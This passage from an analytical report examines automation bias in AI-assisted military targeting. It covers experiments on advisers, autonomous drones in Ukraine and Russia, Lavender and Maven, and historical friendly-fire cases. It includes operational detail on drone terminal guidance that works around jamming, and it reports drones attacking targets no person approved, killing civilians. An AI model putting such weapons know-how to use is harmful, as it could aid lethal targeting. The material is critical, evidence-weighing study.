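Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The term is accurate in that the robot deserved no trust, but the participants could not have known this. The robot said that it could process images and could make mistakes, and nobody ever told the participants who had been right. The image was gone, so they could only compare the robot's opinion with a faint memory. They showed some reluctance to kill, since they were less likely to reverse their answer if they had first identified the target as an ally. Holbrook and colleagues say they intended the task only to make the stakes feel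 serious, not to model how armed forces identify targets.

There may be no checkable answer to the question of how much civilian harm to accept. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied this question in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) with 62 American cadets who had worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. In an imaginary war, the cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving every civilian would result in about six million deaths in total, and saving every soldier in about four million.

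The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and the share was almost identical for those advised by the robot (20 of 41) and those advised by the person (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original answers.

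This shows that the cadets' answers to such questions, and perhaps their views, were easy to change. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the robot and the person. Because the question had no correct answer, the experiment cannot show whether the advice made the cadets' judgement better or worse. It does suggest that the order in which an adviser presents the considerations could affect how many civilians a commander is prepared to put at risk.

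### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | More easily when the system gave details | Fewer approvals on software's advice than on officers' |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | Yes, in the easier rounds | Wrong advice changed 8.3 percent of cadets' answers and 18.2 percent of civilians' (adjusted) |
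| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Yes, but less easily in blurred clips | No significant effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 people | Only from memory | 58.3 percent of answers reversed when the robot disagreed |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | No correct answer existed | 48 percent changed their answer after the first advice |

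The studies probably disagree mostly because the advice was easier to check in one than in the other. The Australian cadets, who could look at the man's hands, ignored the labels, while most of Holbrook's participants, who had only their memories, gave in. There is some evidence for this within the studies too. Participants who did not give in to Holbrook's robot had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who did. Fewer of the Australian cadets said the labels had no effect on them when the video was blurred, though their decisions did not clearly show a greater effect.

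If this is right, automation bias should be worst for targets an officer cannot see for himself. He can look at a truck on a video feed and form his own view. If software identifies a man as a fighter from his phone records and movements, the officer has nothing comparable to look at. Although he is a trained officer and Holbrook's participants were not, his position is then closer to theirs than to the Australian gunners'.

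The Israeli results fit this pattern less well, because participants were most reluctant when they had the least information. This may be because participants who distrusted a proposed strike could decline it and do nothing, whereas those in the aircraft task and the robot experiment had to give one of two answers whatever they thought of the adviser. If so, high stakes would make people more cautious about approving a strike on a machine's advice, but no better at identifying targets. That caution would help much less if the weapon fires unless a supervisor objects, because doing nothing would then let the attack go ahead.

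Expertise probably helps, judging by the difference between West Point cadets and civilians, but that comparison is too messy to show how much. Time pressure seems a poor explanation for these results. The cadets had seven or ten seconds and rarely accepted wrong advice, while Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked on each target. The experiments can't rule out that an officer with four seconds per target would accept wrong advice more often, because none of them compared the same people with the same advice under very different deadlines.

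People's trust in a machine also depends on what they learn about its record. The Australians lost faith in it after seeing it make mistakes, while Holbrook's participants never learned the truth about any target. In war, an officer may not learn for weeks, if ever, who was in a building he approved as a target, so a run of bad recommendations may not reduce his trust. A system that is nearly always right may also make him less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

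In Kahn's aircraft task and Holbrook's drone task, chance determined whether the advice was right, which makes the results hard to apply to good software. Random advice is a sound way to test how much people rely on advice, but it doesn't show whether the person and the machine decide better together. If Holbrook's robot had been right 95 percent of the time, with mistakes independent of the participants' own, and the participants had reacted to disagreement just as they did, their accuracy over all trials would have risen from 72 percent to about 89 percent. Their willingness to back down, which looked so dangerous in the experiment, would have prevented most of their mistakes. They would still have done worse than the robot alone, because they would sometimes have insisted on a wrong answer.

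None of the participants were severely sleep-deprived, newly bereaved, or under pressure from a commander to find more targets. Kahn and colleagues also point out that if an army's standing orders require officers to trust software more than they should, bad strikes will follow even if no individual officer has automation bias. An experiment on one person at a screen would not detect this problem, so its results cannot refute reports that a particular headquarters approved targets carelessly.

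### Whether explanations and training help

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made participants less averse to the software. Whether that is desirable depends on which recommendations they became more willing to accept.

An experiment that counts only how often people approve a machine's recommendations can miss whether explanations improve their judgment. Suppose a machine recommends 100 attacks, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, an officer approves 60 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Useful explanations help him tell them apart, so he approves 74 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Merely persuasive explanations make him more willing to approve any recommendation, so he approves 66 right ones and 14 wrong ones. Total approvals rise from 68 to 78 with useful explanations and to 80 with persuasive ones, which is nearly the same result. But compared with no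 explanations, the useful ones lead to four fewer wrongful attacks and the persuasive ones to six more.

The abstract's claim that participants evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully is encouraging, since thoughtful officers probably catch more mistakes. But people can think carefully about an explanation and still be misled by it. In the truck example, software might highlight the long tubes and give their resemblance to rockets as the reason for its label. The officer can see the resemblance, but the tubes are irrigation pipes. It would help him more to learn that the last three pictures of the truck show it at a farm supply shop, because he can weigh that evidence against the label.

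Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti that supports this distinction. The review found that automation bias fell most when people had to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple, or that took a lot of effort to follow, could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. In studies of mostly civilian tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no clear difference in their 2024 analysis, but found a tentative benefit in their 2026 update.

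In a good test, researchers would give military personnel a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, explain some of each, and count separately how often participants approved the right ones and the wrong ones. The wrong recommendations would need plausible explanations, like those real software produces when it errs, because obviously silly ones would make explanations look more useful than they are.

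The evidence on training is thinner. The West Point cadets had more training than the civilians and accepted less bad advice, but they were not randomly assigned to it, and the academy's selection of cadets could also explain the difference. An earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI tended to overestimate it, while those who knew more judged it more accurately. If this pattern holds for officers, a two-hour introductory course could leave them worse at judging AI than no course.

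General warnings can also keep people from benefiting from correct advice. The Australian cadets were told that labels could be wrong, and the correct labels gave them no detectable benefit. It would probably be better to let officers practise with the software they will use, so that they see how often it fails and on what. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use labels that are right about 80 percent of the time, so a cadet would have two or three mistakes to find in twelve clips. With software that is right 99 percent of the time, he would have to review about 500 targets to see five mistakes. Trainers would then have to plant extra errors to teach him to recognise them, and he might conclude that the software was much worse than it is.

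## Autonomous weapons and targeting software in current wars

Armies at war use targeting software under pressures that the experiments left out. In Ukraine, both sides mostly use software to steer a drone to a target a person has chosen, though both have reportedly tried drones that select targets without a person. In Gaza and Iran, the best-known systems help people find and process targets. Most public information about these systems comes from governments, manufacturers and anonymous officers, so the source of each claim matters.

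### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

A first-person-view drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera, often steering it straight into the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies interviewed military officials and manufacturers about the software that now helps these pilots. Her report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes a widely used guidance system called VGI-9.

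The pilot enters a PIN, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting functions, and flies it towards the front. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, he switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. When he recognises a target, he locks the software on to it, and the software flies the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails. While the link works, he can still nudge the drone towards a tank's thinner armour.

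A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target truck on his screen, and one algorithm tracks the truck while another flies the drone.

Pilots need this help mostly in the last few hundred metres. Portable jammers protect valuable vehicles out to about 200 or 300 metres, but the software can lock on from about a kilometre away. Hills and buildings also block radio signals. Even a working video link can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. The Hornet attack drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection just before impact, according to a Business Insider article relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

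Armies have also countered jamming with a method that involves less autonomy than terminal guidance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in June 2025 that both sides had struggled to field machine-learning drones and had turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot can keep control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range.

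Once a drone is guiding itself without a link, its operator can't call it off. At 100 kilometres an hour, it takes 36 seconds to fly the last kilometre. Its target lock can also shift from a military truck to the civilian one behind it, and the drone would then hit a target that nobody approved.

Designers can also make a drone destroy itself when it loses its communications link, as UNIAN reports the Latvian interceptor drone Blaze does. An attack drone built this way would be safer for civilians, but it would fail against almost any target protected by jamming, and those are the targets for which Ukrainian pilots most want autonomous guidance.

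### How often guided and unguided drones hit

Bondar reports that guidance raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. These figures come from interviews, and nobody appears to have measured the effect in a trial. Bondar writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but some of those companies sell drones or guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government.

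Bondar also reports that a unit often needs one or two guided drones per target, compared with eight or nine unguided ones. These figures are fairly consistent with the success rates. At 10 to 20 percent, a unit would need five to ten drones per hit on average, and at 70 to 80 percent it would need fewer than two. However, this agreement is weak confirmation if the same people supplied both sets of numbers.

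The size of the improvement depends on the pilot's skill. Bondar's main claim is that guidance makes success three to four times as likely, but frontline operators told her that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. A rise to 75 percent would nearly double the success rate of a pilot who hits with 40 percent of his drones, but would increase a beginner's rate more than sevenfold if he hits with 10 percent. If units gave the first guided drones to their best pilots, or used them mainly against large vehicles in the open, part of the apparent gain came from the pilots or the targets.

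Success is also defined fairly loosely. Operators expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the spot where a hit would destroy it.

More importantly, these figures count any hit on the marked target as a success, even if the pilot marked the wrong thing. Suppose pilots mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one in 2 percent of attacks. If 1,000 unguided drones succeed 15 percent of the time, they hit 150 vehicles, three of them civilian. If 1,000 guided drones succeed 75 percent of the time, they hit 750 vehicles, 15 of them civilian. If the army instead stopped after 150 hits, it would need only 200 guided drones and would still hit three civilian vehicles, but far fewer drones would miss and explode somewhere unintended.

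Guidance could affect the pilots' mistakes too. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. This lets armies use many more pilots, but someone with a day's training may be worse at telling a military truck from a farmer's. However, a pilot who no longer has to struggle with the controls can give more attention to what is on the screen. Nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger.

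In 2024 the Ukrainian armed forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. UNIAN reports that target lock has become more common since then. It quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that all systems on the battlefield still largely have a person in the loop.

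### Russian drones that reportedly choose their own targets

The most discussed claim of full autonomy concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the GUR, took one apart and said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*. Its computer used a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia processor made for robots and other machines that analyse images.

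The recovered parts are good evidence that the drone could process pictures on board. It may have done so to find its position by comparing the ground with stored photographs, to steer to a target a person had marked, or to search for a target. The dismantled drone also carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Where there was coverage, an operator could perhaps have received pictures and sent commands. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that no independent source had confirmed the agency's description of the V2U as an AI weapon.

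The evidence that V2U drones operate without human control is stronger for later versions. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe (2026) reports that V2Us from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication, and infers that no operator controlled them. McAuliffe worries that Russia's and Ukraine's technology is advancing faster than their rules for keeping people in control.

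If that is right, nobody could have approved a target during the flight, but somebody could have chosen it before launch. A Tomahawk missile can also reach a building without help, after a person has chosen the building. To show that a V2U picks its own targets, investigators would need to know what its software was looking for.

Better evidence of this kind exists for another drone, the Molniya, a cheap Russian model that resembles a small aeroplane. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that researchers read unencrypted data on a recovered module and found terrain images and code showing which categories of objects the system had learned to recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. According to Ukrainian officials and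 experts, a drone of this type killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

A list of object categories is much stronger evidence than a missing antenna that a drone chooses its own targets, because a drone flying to one fixed point has less need for such a list. But the list could also help a drone recognise an object whose approximate position its operators had already entered. The software would then choose among a few fuel tanks at one site, which gives it far less freedom than searching a district for anything that looks like a fuel tank. Similarly, McAuliffe calls the Zaporizhzhia drone partially autonomous because people picked the general area and the software picked the final strike point.

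It is unclear how many such drones Russia uses. Serhii Beskrestnov, a military technology adviser to the Ukrainian government, found a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer. According to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, he had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U, and thought Russia and Ukraine were both in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat. He later said that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*.

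If "dozens" means 50 a day, the total is about 1,500 a month in one sector. That is too many for an isolated test but few compared with the more than 150,000 drones a month that Ukraine alone was building in 2024. The count may also include drones that only navigate by themselves, since Beskrestnov was describing both abilities. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the machine vision in large-scale use takes over only after an operator has chosen the target.

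Russia has very likely fielded drones that nobody can control after launch, and it is fairly likely that some of them choose what to hit within an area. The physical evidence is real, but most of it has come through Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

### Ukraine's autonomous drones

The evidence for Ukraine's own autonomous drones is weaker, because it consists almost entirely of statements by people who built or promoted them.

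Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The Times of London that Ukraine had spent several months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, according to Цензор.НЕТ's *Российские дроны с ИИ самостоятельно выбирают цель*, a Ukrainian news report. He said that the system had attacked fuel stores and military vehicles, and that no civilian had died. McAuliffe adds that the drone had no contact with a pilot and is not in mass production.

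The minister's basic claim is more believable because he was in a position to know about such tests and was admitting to something that many governments would like to ban. His claim about civilians deserves less confidence. Ukraine does not control Crimea, so its investigators cannot visit the places it hits there, and a drone without a radio cannot send back pictures of what it struck. Ukraine might have learned something from satellites or informants, but confirming from a distance that nobody was working beside a fuel tank would be difficult. A fuel depot also stays in place, so people can choose it in advance, while software that searches for military vehicles has to distinguish them from civilian ones.

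Fedorov had announced in May 2025, when he was digital transformation minister, that a "mother drone" had carried two small attack drones behind enemy lines in its first combat use. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine’s AI-powered ‘mother drone’ sees first combat use, minister says*, he said the system had a range of up to 300 kilometres and that the small drones could find and hit aircraft or air defences by themselves. This description of the drones' capabilities does not establish whether a person had approved the targets on that mission.

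Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer, described a test in which drones flew to an area with no link to a human operator and attacked whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, in SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-powered Terminator drones made first killings without human control*. He said the drones hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. No footage shows the attack. Soldiers later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and investigators concluded from those observations that the autonomous drones had caused the deaths.

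Bodies and a burnt truck near a front line are weak evidence because they could have several causes, and Small Wars Journal reports that this was a single test. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story. The journal reports that he wants to change Ukraine's rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous drones to intercept other drones.

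Even if the test went as he described, it would show little about distinction. As in Heyns's example of an area without civilians, people spared civilians by choosing the place, and the machine would have killed a farmer there just as it would a soldier.

Other claims are less clear. McAuliffe mentions reports of autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, but these may have been programmed to fly to targets that people had selected. Soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described a drone called Bumblebee, from a company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), it can pick a particular target out of a database, lock on to it, and work with or without a pilot. That could mean the drone is fully autonomous, or only that it can stay locked on to a target when its signal is jammed.

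Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 shows how blurred the boundary between human and autonomous targeting is. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft with drones it had smuggled close to the bases in lorries. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, software kept them on a planned route and triggered the warheads when it detected a target. People had chosen the bases and planned the routes, but if a drone had two parked bombers in front of it, the software may have selected which one to hit.

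The two countries also define human control differently. According to McAuliffe, Ukrainian defence ministry guidelines require a person to verify the target before the final approach. Russia requires only that people can set a weapon's parameters or deactivate it. A drone with no radio may count as under human control by that standard, because somebody set its parameters before launch. The Ukrainian rule is much stricter, but the Crimean tests are hard to reconcile with it unless the ministry exempts experiments. Each country's rules are therefore unreliable evidence of what its army does.

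Some Ukrainian manufacturers are more cautious than Kokhanovskyy. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Irina Terekh, who runs the drone and missile maker Fire Point, says a person should make the final decision. An expert quoted in the same article worries that, on a 200-kilometre flight without contact, a software error could make the drone a danger to civilians or friendly troops.

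McAuliffe reports that there is no reliable count of drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate or guide themselves, but that they make up a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides have used. Drones that choose their own targets must be an even smaller share. None of the accounts records how many wrong targets these drones attacked, so there is almost no evidence from the war so far on whether they choose targets better or worse than pilots.

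### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's best-known targeting systems produce lists of targets and do not fly drones or missiles. Lavender ranks people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender by the journalist Yuval Abraham. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found that about 10 percent were mistakes, and then let officers treat the list as reliable. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that the person was a man.

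If the 10 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This is not a count of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and its strikes also killed many people other than their targets. The 10 percent figure also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. It covers only mistakes about who belonged on the list, so it would not include a strike on a correctly listed man's house after he had left.

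Checking whether the target is a man would catch very few of these mistakes. Suppose one in ten of the 3,700 wrongly listed people was a woman. An officer who rejected every woman would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 wrongly listed men. If the list should contain only men, he would never wrongly overrule the software, so by the earlier break-even test his review would make the list more accurate, but it would still be a very poor review. To identify a wrongly listed policeman, or a man with the same name as a fighter, he would need other intelligence and time to read it.

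The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

Part of the disagreement may come from a gap between rules and practice. An army can require an independent examination that hurried officers skip, so both statements about review could be true. The disagreement about what Lavender does is harder to resolve. Cross-referencing phone records, contacts and movements can produce either an organized file for an analyst or a score, and outsiders cannot tell which the officers saw.

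The officers' accounts are valuable because the officers were there and several described the same practice. But six people cannot represent every unit, and officers who were troubled by what they did are more likely to talk to a reporter. The army has obvious reasons to deny careless killing, and it has not released the records that would resolve the dispute. The claim that some officers approved targets after very little review seems credible. The 10 percent figure is less certain because outsiders have not seen the sample behind it.

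*Black Box Warfare* found reluctance among Israeli personnel. This does not contradict the officers, who said that superiors had already decided how far to trust the list.

People also set the limits on civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Even a perfectly accurate list would not have protected a target's neighbours under such an order. More careful review might not have either, since officers could have approved those strikes knowing who was in the building.

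### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS, or about one every 86 seconds.

That pace may be compatible with careful review. The number of targets alone doesn't show how long staff spent on each one, because that also depends on how many people were checking. If they spent two hours on each target, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, which 167 people could finish in one 12-hour shift. If they spent one minute on each, two people could finish in a day.

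Many of the first day's targets were probably fixed sites, such as air bases and missile depots, that analysts had studied long before the war. Air forces have attacked hundreds of prepared targets in a day without software like Maven, as the United States did at the start of the Iraq war in 2003. For prepared targets, Maven may have helped mainly by quickly matching aircraft and weapons to them. That would be shared targeting in a weak sense, since the software would have organised attacks on targets that people had chosen.

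Target files prepared in advance can be out of date, because a building's use can change after analysts last looked at it. A fast system processes outdated information into an attack as efficiently as accurate information. The danger changes once an air force has hit the sites it prepared for, because more of its targets will then be mobile launchers and other things it has just found. People have less time to check each one, and the software has more influence over what they look at.

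In current American practice, AI may help detect, identify or rank targets, while a person keeps the authority to decide on the attack (Small Wars Journal, 2026). This does not show how carefully people use that authority.

To judge the quality of review in Iran, outsiders would need to know how many targets Maven proposed, how many of those reviewers rejected and why, and how long the reviews took. A rejection rate of 30 percent would suggest that reviewers were checking the proposals, although it might also mean that the software was bad. A rate near zero would be worrying unless the targets had already been through months of checks.

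### When every strike is lawful

Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany think that targeting software could greatly increase destruction even if it made no mistakes. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies leave many of these targets alone out of mercy, because an attack would not be worth the trouble, or because they lack the capacity. Shereshevsky and Shany call this the principle of restraint. Software that finds targets quickly removes part of the limit on capacity, so armies can come much closer to destroying everything the law allows.

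Shereshevsky illustrates this with a traditional process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and a software system that identifies 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose the army attacks every target and each strike kills two civilians, which is not excessive for that target. The traditional process leads to 200 civilian deaths and the software to 36,500. The rule of proportionality does not prevent this, because officers apply it to each attack and never to the total.

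This makes the earlier worry about the number of strikes more serious. An officer could spend a whole day reviewing each target and still approve it, because better review reduces mistakes and there are none in this example.

One remedy they explore is a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike unlawful if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow software-assisted strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" would be hard to define. He also warns that the rule must not encourage defenders to protect their troops from attack by hiding them among civilians.

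A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would not prevent any of the 36,500 deaths in the example, because each strike kills only two people. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would reduce the total to 730 deaths from 365 strikes if one target in 50 qualified. Only this second version of the remedy deals directly with the problem of scale, and armies would resist it most.

Both versions apply only if software helped with the strike, so an army could try to avoid them by asking an analyst to write up the same target by hand, or by insisting that its software was only a database. It might also switch to a less accurate manual process to escape the stricter limit, and kill more people per strike. A rule that applied to every attack, however the army found the target, would avoid these problems, but it would be an even bigger change to the law.

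Shereshevsky calls the argument theoretical and raises a serious objection to it. In a bitter war in a crowded city, an army might pursue targets just as widely without the software, up to the limit of what its people could do. Armies can destroy cities without long target lists. In March 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night without having to identify each building.

The objection is strongest for an army that does not care about the law. But an army that wants to stay within the law, or appear to, has to name particular targets, because bombing a whole district to hit fighters somewhere in it is illegal today. The length of its target list therefore limits how much it can destroy, as do its supplies of bombs, aircraft and crews. If an air force can make only 20 attacks a day, raising its list from 50 targets to 100 changes which targets it hits but not how many, and might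 let it choose those with the fewest civilians nearby.

Israel's record suggests that policy matters a great deal. The army has said it was already using AI to find targets in its 11-day war in Gaza in May 2021, in which about 250 Palestinians died. In the first 11 weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Gaza's health ministry counted more than 20,000 deaths, over ten times as many per day. The software had presumably improved, but it cannot have been the only cause, because the later war also had different aims, a ground invasion and looser limits on civilian deaths. Commanders adopted a policy of widespread bombing, which software may have made easier to carry out.

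### Missing comparisons

Measuring the software's effect would require knowing what the same army would have done in the same war without it. Gaza offers no such comparison, because the Israeli army changed its rules, aims and use of AI at about the same time. In the Iranian campaign, no comparable group of American headquarters worked without Maven.

Ukraine comes closest to allowing a fair comparison, because its brigades did not all receive guidance modules at once. Researchers could compare brigades that had the modules with those still waiting for them on similar stretches of front. But commanders may have sent the first modules to their best units, or to those facing the worst jamming. A better test would choose some crews in each brigade at random to use guided drones for a few weeks. This would cause little disruption while modules are scarce, since some crews have to wait anyway.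 The brigades could record wrongly marked vehicles as well as hits.

The armies already hold much of the other evidence. Targeting software can log what it proposed, who approved it and how long approval took, and an independent reviewer with security clearance could compare a sample of those logs with later findings about who died. Armies have reasons besides hiding mistakes to keep the logs secret, since they could show an enemy how to avoid detection. But a reviewer could publish totals, such as the share of approved targets that turned out to be civilian, without revealing how the software works.

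Drones that choose their own targets may leave less evidence of how an attack happened. When a pilot flies a drone into a truck, his screen can record what he saw and when he marked the truck. A drone with no radio sends nothing back, and its memory will often be destroyed with the target. Unless designers add a recorder that survives the explosion, investigators will have the least evidence about attacks in which no person made the final choice.

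## Investigated cases of mistaken strikes

After some mistaken strikes, investigators have reconstructed what the machines showed, what the people believed and who could have stopped the attack. Official inquiries reported on the Vincennes, the helicopters over Iraq and the Patriot shootings. Public knowledge of two strikes in 2026, on a school in Iran and near a petrol station in Ukraine, still comes mostly from journalists and anonymous officials. Nobody can repeat these events with a different weapon, so any claim about what would have prevented the deaths is a judgement.

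### An airliner over the Persian Gulf, 1988

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. The American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the airliner's route. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired at the airliner, which he believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's inquiry, reported his findings in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar to computers that track aircraft, had recorded a plane climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data and thought the plane was descending towards them at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.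 The plane was nine miles away when the missiles hit it.

Fogarty reportedly found that Aegis measured the plane's height and course correctly. The ship's data tapes also show that the plane continuously transmitted a Mode III code, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. Both airliners and military aircraft use that mode, so the code alone didn't identify the plane as an airliner. Some writers say that the machine correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it, but accurate measurements of height and course don't show that Aegis made that identification.

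Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the plane had not come to join the fight. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted an officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. In effect, Rogers was waiting for proof that the plane was harmless, and his own ship's computers held some of the best evidence.

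The first official account repeated the crew's mistake. Crowe said the plane was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

A system that compared the crew's claims with its own measurements would probably have saved the airliner. It could have warned Rogers before the launch that the plane was climbing, not descending as his officers had said. The Pentagon's remedies included changing the displays that show approaching aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

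Whether full autonomy would have prevented the attack depends on the software's rules. A system programmed to fire at every unidentified aircraft that ignored radio warnings and came within ten miles would have killed the same 290 people. A rule against firing at aircraft climbing in a civilian corridor would have saved them, but an enemy pilot could have exploited it. Removing the automation would have helped little, because a crew can't reliably identify a plane by eye at nine miles.

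### Two helicopters over Iraq, 1994

The F-15 pilots who shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq flew. The helicopters were carrying American, French, British and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel, as Cummings recounts in Technology and Society.

Electronic identification mostly failed, partly because the helicopters were sending a code that was wrong for that area. Both pilots flew past the helicopters to identify them by sight, but the second already knew what the first thought he had seen. The pilots never heard that the helicopters had permission to be there.

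Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, the pilots were in no immediate danger. They could have followed the helicopters for a few minutes while someone asked who was flying them.

A shared list of permitted flights, along with missiles that could not be fired until a controller had resolved any conflict, would probably have prevented the attack. Good image-recognition software might also have helped, since machines can learn to tell one helicopter from another. But a fully autonomous fighter would have received the same failed signals, and might well have fired if its software had made the same identification error as the pilots.

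### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Another battery wrongly tracked a second American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response.

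In both shootings the software mistook a crewed aircraft for an incoming missile. Patriot operators see icons that display the computer's conclusions rather than the aircraft itself, as MIT Technology Review explains. The system exchanges coded signals with friendly planes, but the British jet did not answer, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the jet as friendly if they had known more about what else was flying.

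Those investigators counted the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributing cause, but the word is misleading because in air defence it describes a unit cut off from its headquarters. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that a US Army briefing made two separate recommendations, to operate the Patriots manually and to avoid "autonomous fire units". Following only the first would leave a crew in control of the launch button but with only an icon on which to base the decision.

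According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon advisory panel called the Defense Science Board found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also found that the identification systems performed poorly and that nobody had managed to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

The army had good reason to expect trouble. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, told Government Executive that tests as early as the 1990s had revealed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the deficiency "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

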